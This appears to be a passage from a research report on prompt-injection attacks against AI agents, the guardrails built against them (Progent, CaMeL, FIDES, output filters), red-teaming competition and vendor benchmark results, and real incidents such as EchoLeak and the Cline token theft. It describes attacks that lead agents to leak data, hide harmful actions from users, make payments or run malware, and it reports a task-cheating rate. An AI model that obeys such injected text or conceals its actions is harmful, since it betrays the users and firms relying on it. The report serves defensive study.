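AutoDojo's attacker had to guess which defence it faced, but Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, wrote an attack specifically for Progent. It targeted the model that updates Progent's rules, and presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step that the task required. If the attack worked, the model would update the rules to allow the action, and Progent would let it through.

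The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The tests used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Without a guardrail, the standard static attack succeeded in 25.8% of scenarios on average. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the attack designed to beat Progent succeeded in 2.6%. These averages include the office setting, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. Excluding that setting, they are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

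The new attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that making the malicious step sound harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They used a single template and no automated search, so this was a much easier test than the 800-attempt searches that Nasr and colleagues ran. Repeating the study three times produced almost the same results, but those runs didn't test how Progent would handle a better attack. Progent's designers had run their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o and found attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

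CaMeL's separation between planning and reading can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that would carry out any instructions the file contained, with a branch for each tool. This gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent, and two attacks succeeded with policy checks switched off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility collapsed. An owner who tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks gives it the same kind of task.

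Newer designs are still often tested against fixed attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a guardrail that also covers false memories and malicious tool descriptions. In one of its examples, a user's approval for an earlier task doesn't carry over to the next, which would help against the planted memories that Patlan and colleagues used. But the paper tests the guardrail against only six fixed attack strategies.

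### A filter on outgoing text

A much simpler guardrail checks what the model is about to send. This filter let no secrets through in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study by the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing.

The researchers put a login token, a database ID and an escalation code in a model's system prompt. An attacking model sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds, and built on the ones that got furthest. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. A system-prompt rule against revealing credentials failed in round 49, and sandwiching lasted until round 277. In both cases, the attack made little progress for many rounds and then suddenly caused a serious leak, so a shorter test would have made the guardrails look much better.

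The filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. All the other guardrails combined also worked fairly well without the filter. They allowed 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, none of which contained a complete secret.

The count of zero leaks shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies of a secret, but it provides little evidence about disguised copies, because the scoring program also searched for exact text. If the model had encoded a password or spelled it out one character at a time, the reply could have passed the filter and the scorer would have missed the leak. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

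Keeping known secrets is also easier than protecting an agent. The filter had the secrets in advance and only had to look for them, but a fraudulent payment contains no secret to look for. The attacker in this study also wrote to the model directly, as a user would, and the model had no mailbox or payment tool. The study is good evidence for using program code to check the replies of a model that holds passwords, but it doesn't show that such a check would prevent a fraudulent payment.

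### Where the rules fail

An action-level guardrail enforces its rules even when they are wrong. If the model that writes Progent's rules lets the assistant email anyone when the task only involves the bookkeeper, Progent won't stop the assistant from sending the customer list to a stranger. People can write fixed rules that override the model's, but they have to anticipate what each tool could do.

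Guardrails that track the origin of data depend on correct labels. They normally treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in a paragraph from a supplier's email, an injection in that paragraph becomes trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

FIDES also assumes that its tool descriptions are trustworthy. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) points out that an outsider may have written them. The makers of a malicious tool can word its description so that the agent prefers it to others, and honest makers do much the same to get their tools noticed. A firm that installs a third-party invoice reader may therefore be letting an outsider put text into the planning model's prompt.

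Labels can also disappear when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection stored in a database, which one agent reads and passes to an email agent. The email agent's planning model treats the incoming text as a request, so the injection can change the plan and make the agent send private information to the attacker. If the same text had arrived in an ordinary email, CaMeL would have kept it away from the planning model.

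Information can escape without appearing in any message. Suppose an injection gets the assistant to open one web page if a customer's four-digit code is above 5,000 and another if it isn't. Neither request contains the code, but an attacker who runs both pages can tell from the visit whether the code is above 5,000. There are 10,000 possible codes, and 14 yes-or-no signals can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, so 14 well-chosen visits would reveal the code. FIDES controls data that flows directly into a tool call, but not what someone can infer from the choice, order or timing of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such leaks would, in effect, stop an agent from using any tool with visible effects once it had read something confidential. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system.

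An attacker may not need to break any rule. For example, Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop someone from tricking an agent into choosing their product from several valid options, because the user asked for the purchase. These guardrails also don't protect the agent's answers to its user. If an injection makes the agent report that a supplier's new bank details are genuine, the user may make the payment themselves.

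The invoice with false bank details falls between these cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's designers don't intend it to prevent payments directed by a document, and that four separate systems encountered the same few cases. Labels can show that the account number came from the invoice, but not whether it belongs to the supplier. Blocking all such payments stops the assistant from paying new suppliers, and allowing them lets the fraud through. The firm needs another source of information, such as an existing record of the supplier's account.

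### The cost in useful work

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rates in Ma and colleagues' study but usually the largest loss of clean utility, which fell by 25 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. Its designers had found a much smaller loss on OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without a guardrail. One likely reason is that planning without seeing the data is hard, and most of the models in the later study were weaker than o3. Even o3 used almost three times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it.

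Tracking the origin of data doesn't have to reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes this much. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, neither CaMeL nor ROPE let through any attack in the banking setting, but the agent completed 13 of the 16 ordinary tasks with ROPE and only 6 with CaMeL. Progent lowered the completion rate by between 4 and 11 percentage points across the three settings combined. Those settings include only 57 ordinary tasks in total, so a difference of one or two points is a single task and means little.

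The results were much worse on AgentDyn. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's clean utility from 46.7% to 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%. In the everyday-assistance setting, GPT-4o-mini with Progent completed 5% of its ordinary tasks, while 28.5% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. A long task can fail if the guardrail blocks any one step, whereas an attack may need only one call that the rules allow. ROPE did far better, with clean utility of 43.3% and 25.0% on the two models and adaptive attack success rates of 2.9% and 0.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have required writing extensive policies for each setting. In the AgentDyn paper's own tests, CaMeL completed no tasks on any model.

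FIDES, an agent built by Costa and colleagues, shows that a better design can recover some of the lost utility. Under the same kind of policy enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on GPT-4o than a basic agent without hidden variables, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. Policy enforcement stopped the basic agent from acting as soon as it read untrusted text, while FIDES could often work without showing that text to the main model. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3%.

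These guardrails also add time and expense. In the LaunchSafe test, Progent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Progent is easier to install than the others because it can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt its planning software. Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and report that it protected them on an adapted version of AgentDojo.

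## How well do current models resist skilled attackers?

Prompt injections succeed far less often against the most robust current models than against the models of early 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in a test of 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. But the result covers only one product setting, and red-teamers had probably written the attacks in advance. Outside testers have since found attacks that work on Opus 5 and on every other model they tried.

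### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, the firm behind the Shade attack tool, held the Agent Red Teaming Challenge in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour in the challenge.

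Contestants could attack directly or indirectly, and indirect attacks did much better.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are shares of user sessions. Dividing successes by attempts gives only about 3.4%, presumably because one session could include many attempts. Contestants chose which kind of attack to use, so the two columns aren't a controlled comparison. The indirect column matters more for the small firm, because strangers can email its assistant but can't log in as its owner.

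The ART benchmark consists of 4,700 of the successful attacks, all from spring 2025. Ten attacks were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario that year, but those models are now out of date. By June 2026, Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting ART results because they no longer distinguished one model from the next. These scores show real progress, but only against the attacks in the benchmark.

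### Attacks that stay hidden from the user

Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, was the one with 464 participants mentioned earlier. It covered only indirect attacks. Contestants usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

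Concealment matters just as much for payments, because the small firm's owner can't ask the bank to stop a transfer he hasn't noticed. Agent software often logs tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect in practice.

Code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it hid the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the code, and two used only the language model. The researchers based the pass mark on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one.

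Across all 13 models tested, 8,648 of 271,588 attack attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both.

These rates leave out hijackings that the agent's reply gave away. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply:

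16% × 53% ≈ 8.5%.

For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed the second check. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests the agent took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. This is approximate because a few scenarios used only one check. A visible attack gives the user a chance to react, but it can still do permanent damage, for instance by sending the customer list to a stranger.

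Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). This order didn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

### Why the competition rates aren't real-world frequencies

The contestants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which tools the agent had used and exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Gray Swan had also asked companies to switch off any filters they normally run around their models.

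In other ways, the contestants' job was harder. They had only one turn per attempt, so they couldn't build on the agent's replies, although they could start again with a new text. They also usually had to hide the attack, which may not matter to a thief who needs only one quick transfer.

The average also depends on who took part and where they spent their time. Anyone could enter, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Contestants could switch freely between scenarios and between models, whose names Gray Swan had disguised. Most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the large gaps between models, but it makes the exact percentages unreliable.

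Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given the information the attackers had, but the rates average over beginners and experts, so they can't be an upper bound on what an expert would achieve. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is more useful here. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, with an average of a little over 300 attempts on each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

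The number of successful attacks can overstate their variety. The researchers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new. In the benchmark they built from the successful attacks, one group of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one contestant, worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026) warns of this problem in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* and reports that training on more attacks had left some agents easier to hijack. Developers who cite thousands of attacks should also report how many different kinds they found.

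For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end of the contest, and contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. This suggests that a few weeks of public testing will not find all the weaknesses.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models, plus two that hadn't been in the competition. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

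The 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models far more often than the rest did. Between 44% and 81% of them succeeded against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks a strong model may therefore be able to reuse the attack against many others.

Most successful attacks in a competition are against weak models, so a benchmark that simply samples from those attacks will make strong models look very secure. To avoid this, Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks that worked on many models, but those attacks still weren't written for the model being tested.

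More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and the success rate of attacks against it was weak (r = −0.31), and with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K2, though the two models had similar exam scores. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer and its training methods matter more than capability.

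### Results for different types of use

Anthropic publishes separate results for agents that write code, operate a computer through the screen, and browse the web, and the results differ widely. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in the coding scenarios within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a computer without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%), the same rate as for Opus 4.5. Safeguards lowered this to 8 scenarios (57.1%).

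A firm that read only the coding result would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was immune to attack. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that one reason coding agents often do well may be that realistic coding sessions resemble the examples developers use in safety training.

The perfect coding score did not hold in a later version of the test, where Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker may have improved, but the model may also have got worse. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was less robust against injections than Opus 4.7, as the blogger cozypet noted. Because Anthropic changes its tests from one release to the next, comparisons are more reliable between models that it tested together.

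Anthropic did this for four models in the Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when the models reasoned at length before acting. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and 10 at each browser scenario.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
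|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

"Probes" here are detectors that flag anything in a tool's output that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines them with a second classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous, so an attack has to get past both a text-level guardrail and an action-level one.

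In its text, Anthropic emphasises the share of attempts that succeeded, which looks more reassuring than the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, attempts succeeded in four scenarios.

In computer use, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one of 14 scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and the reported overall success rate of 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes, or roughly one in every 13 attempts in that scenario. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the share in which the attacker would succeed at least once in 200 attempts runs from about 1% to 31%.

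The two tests also differ in how far the attacker adapted. For computer use, Anthropic optimised Shade directly on the test scenarios. For coding, it also optimised Shade on its test scenarios, but against earlier models before using it on the newer ones, so Shade wasn't trained on Opus 5's responses. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself would probably do better, so the coding figures may be too low. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether Shade trained with the probes running, which matters a great deal for the columns that include them.

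Letting a model reason at length helped in some settings and hurt in others. In coding, it reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0%, but in the browser it raised the share from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Among the newest models, the more capable ones weren't always more robust. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios, while Sonnet 5, from a less capable class, failed in 9. Opus 5 is much more robust than Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic changed something specific in its training, but Sonnet 5 is still Anthropic's most robust model in the browser without added safeguards.

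### Has Anthropic solved browser injection?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the model's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, given that OpenAI had said in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

The test had some strengths. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic selected the scenarios so that the agent always saw the injection. Code, not a language model, checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic also kept the 129 environments out of its training data.

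But the zero is a result for a product, not for the model itself. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 reasoned at length and in 15 when it didn't. In those 11 scenarios, the attacks succeeded repeatedly, on average about four times out of ten.

Auto mode also seems to provide most of the protection. It reduced failures for Opus 4.8, a much weaker model in this test, from 81 to 1. A firm that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without adding safeguards would have only the model's own resistance.

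Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so users who leave auto mode off have the probes alone, a setup between the bare model and Anthropic's safest setting. Anthropic left this setup out of the browser test because it wanted to compare the other two. Its failure rate is therefore unpublished, though some customers will be using it.

It's less clear whether the attacks were adaptive. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive and groups it with tests of attackers who refine their methods by interacting with the model. But it also says the 129 environments already contained high-quality attacks, reports ten attempts per environment for each model, and doesn't describe anyone revising an attack after auto mode blocked it. Most likely, red-teamers wrote the attacks beforehand and Anthropic replayed them against each model, which would make this a static test with unusually good attacks.

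If the attacks are a fair sample of what skilled people would write, then by the rule of three, no failures in 129 scenarios means the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a limit ten times lower, but ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If auto mode failed in one scenario out of 50, Anthropic would still see no failures in about 7% of 129-scenario tests.

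A 2% rate might be acceptable for an agent that compares train times, but the small firm's assistant reads mail from strangers every day and can send money. The limit also doesn't cover attacks written to beat auto mode.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that an outside firm carried out for Anthropic. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that product, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time. This shows that a skilled attacker can defeat auto mode even after a test in which every attack failed. It doesn't refute the browser result, because Rehberger's sample was small and he attacked a coding agent.

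Anthropic's published browser results don't include figures for how well the agent completes tasks when it isn't under attack, so it is also unclear whether auto mode blocks much ordinary work, as PIGuard did.

When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a live bug bounty for Opus 5, in which people earn money by attacking the model themselves. This is a more direct test, and Anthropic had reported one for earlier models. On the published evidence, Anthropic has made browser injection much harder for users who keep auto mode on. That is a considerable achievement, but the evidence doesn't show that the problem is solved.

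### How the leading models compare

Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with other companies' models, using the benchmark that replaced ART. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government institutes and several developers. The benchmark is static, with 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, all taken from an earlier competition. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was the most robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models; the rates for Terra and Luna were 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded in 3.1% of cases, which is still higher than the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

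Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the test setup should favour its competitors, because it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. However, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models after the Arena, and they could use these in training. A developer that uses the data well may therefore do better on later Gray Swan tests than against attackers with a different style.

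Both main competitors have since released stronger models. In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor (which shares its name with the guardrail described earlier) published *FrontierBreach*, which tests 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company took the tasks from an existing benchmark of professional work and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real software. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

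In December, Gray Swan launched its own public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's prompt injection results. The table shows these alongside results from the other two tests.

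| Model | 28-scenario benchmark, within 15 attempts | Long office tasks, five runs | Hazard tracker, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% | – |
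| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | – | 94.3% |

Google's Gemini 4 models did best in both of the newer tests, with Anthropic's close behind on the tracker. The order of Carbon and Argon differs between the two tests, so they are probably about equally resistant. In the office tasks, the percentages are all multiples of 1/210, which suggests that Carbon's 2.4% represents five successful attacks out of 210. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2% to 4.6% for Carbon and from 5.8% to 14.2% for Opus 5, so the difference between these two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

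Opus 5's rate was 2.0% in a test that Anthropic chose to publish and 10.0% in one from a company that sells protection against such attacks and advertises its high success rates. Both figures may be correct, because the second test used different tasks and newer attacks, and an agent reads more text during a long task. A buyer who sees only one figure could misjudge how much to trust the model.

The gap between the best and worst models is much harder to explain away. A small firm that connects an open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to its mailbox would face far more risk than one that uses Gemini 4, at least until it adds its own guardrails. But openness isn't the only factor, since xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model, did worst in the office tasks.

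None of the three tests shows what an attacker could do by studying one model for weeks. Gray Swan was involved in two of them, so those two aren't fully independent of each other. The company says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. But it also works with the developers it evaluates, and it supplies the attack tool that Anthropic uses.

### What developers leave out

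OpenAI's own figures for its newest models are hard to interpret because they come mostly from secondary reports. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. PromptArmor's test puts the two models in the opposite order, though the difference is within the margin of error. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones.

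The figure for direct attacks hardly matters to the small firm, because its owner isn't trying to attack his own assistant. If 97.13% of indirect attacks are stopped, about one in 35 gets through. Without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed, readers can't compare that rate with Anthropic's 2.0% within 15 attempts or with a result for 200.

VentureBeat, writing about the Opus 4.8 results in mid-2026, found that only Anthropic broke its figures down by type of use. This matters because the rates vary so much. A single average for Opus 4.6 across coding and computer use would have hidden both the perfect score and the 78.6%. Similarly, Gemini 4's good results on outside tests don't show how it does in a browser as opposed to a mailbox.

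Anthropic publishes the most, so its gaps are the most visible. It doesn't report figures for Cowork without auto mode or for clean utility, nor does it say how much time its red-teamers spent or whether they could see auto mode's decisions. News coverage of Gray Swan's tracker gave a task-cheating rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's latest flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, but no separate rate for prompt injection.

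## What has happened to agents in real use?

Outsiders have hijacked agents in real use, but the losses known by early December 2026 are small. In the largest well-documented theft, someone took cryptocurrency worth up to $200,000, and most of it later came back.

Accounts of attacks on agents often mix evidence of very different strength. When researchers break a live product using their own test data, they show that an attack can work, but nobody loses anything. Hostile text on a public web page is evidence that someone is attempting an attack, though perhaps no agent has ever obeyed it. Attacks that cause an unwilling victim a loss are much rarer.

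### Demonstrations on live products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak private data to an attacker. They called the attack EchoLeak. Willison (2025) describes it as an extension of a method that had already worked on a dozen products. In that method, injected text makes the assistant find private data and write it into the address of a link to the attacker's server. The user has to click the link to send the data, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

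Copilot was exposed because it could read strangers' emails alongside confidential files and could put outside links in its answers. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections and a filter to remove links, but Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, four months after it was reported. Customers didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

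Also in May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed an attack through a connector that lets agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers set up an account with one public project and several private ones. Anyone can file a bug report (an "issue") on a public project, and the researchers filed one containing an injection. When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the private projects and published details from them in the public one, including the owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

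The connector worked as designed. It gave the agent access to private projects while the agent was reading text from strangers, and GitHub couldn't fix that by changing its own software. The guardrail was the Claude Desktop app's default request for confirmation before each tool call, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. It recommends a rule that lets the agent open only one project per session, and it sells software that enforces such rules. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop any job that needs two projects.

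*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) describes an attack on the assistant in Bunq's app, which answers customers' questions about their accounts. Bunq is a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and writes an injection in the payment's description. When the customer asks to see recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and can then show a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. A limit on tool calls would not prevent this, because the assistant only has to answer a question. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, found the weakness in its own tests and helped Bunq secure the assistant.

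Demonstrations like these have continued as models have improved. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams successfully attacked agents over ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

### Hostile text in the wild

In April 2026, Google published a study of how often people plant prompt injections on public web pages. The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month, for well-known injection phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page's topic, and people reviewed what remained.

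Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and some wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed two types as malicious: attempts to steal data, which were few and simple, and commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It also found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

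The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period to forecast from. The archive also leaves out most social media.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

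Site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in user contributions such as comments. With a smaller number of injections from two other sources included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template is an instruction to produce random numbers, which might annoy the operator of an automated scraper but wouldn't steal anything.

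Both studies probably miss the attacks that matter most to the small firm, because they start from known phrases and a notice of new bank details would match none of them. No one can scan private mailboxes this way either, so the figures don't measure how many injected invoices are in circulation.

Security companies have found more dangerous examples by looking for them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week as Google's. According to Particle News, Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites, including one meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer and one requesting a secret key. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, another security company, had found sites with hidden text that steered agents into cryptocurrency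 payments. These collections are small and have no denominator, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

One case from October 2026 came closer to causing harm. Coding agents take standing instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, and the firm Forever Security found a hostile one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The firm couldn't determine how the file got there but suspects a compromised website made the browser download it. Both agents follow such files by design, so the firm advised never starting an agent in the Downloads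 folder.

### Attacks that caused a loss

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool made by Cline, a company whose open-source coding agent has about five million installations. The token is the credential that lets Cline release new versions through npm, a public registry of software packages.

The weakness came from an agent that Cline added to its GitHub page in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that the agent could run any command on the temporary machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore make the agent run their program by putting an injection in a report's title.

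Cline let the agent read its code on GitHub and reply to reports, but not change the code. However, the agent's machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that released a test version every night. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, with access to Cline's credentials for publishing nightly releases. Cline required a person to approve each production release. But Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials could publish production releases too, so anyone who stole them could skip the approval.

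The model, Claude Opus 4.5, provided little protection, though it was the most resistant model in Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition. In a copy of Cline's project, it ran Khan's program in every test, but he doesn't say how many tests he made. His injection was disguised as a step the job required, like many of the injections that beat sandwiching.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked every token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked didn't show the exposed one.

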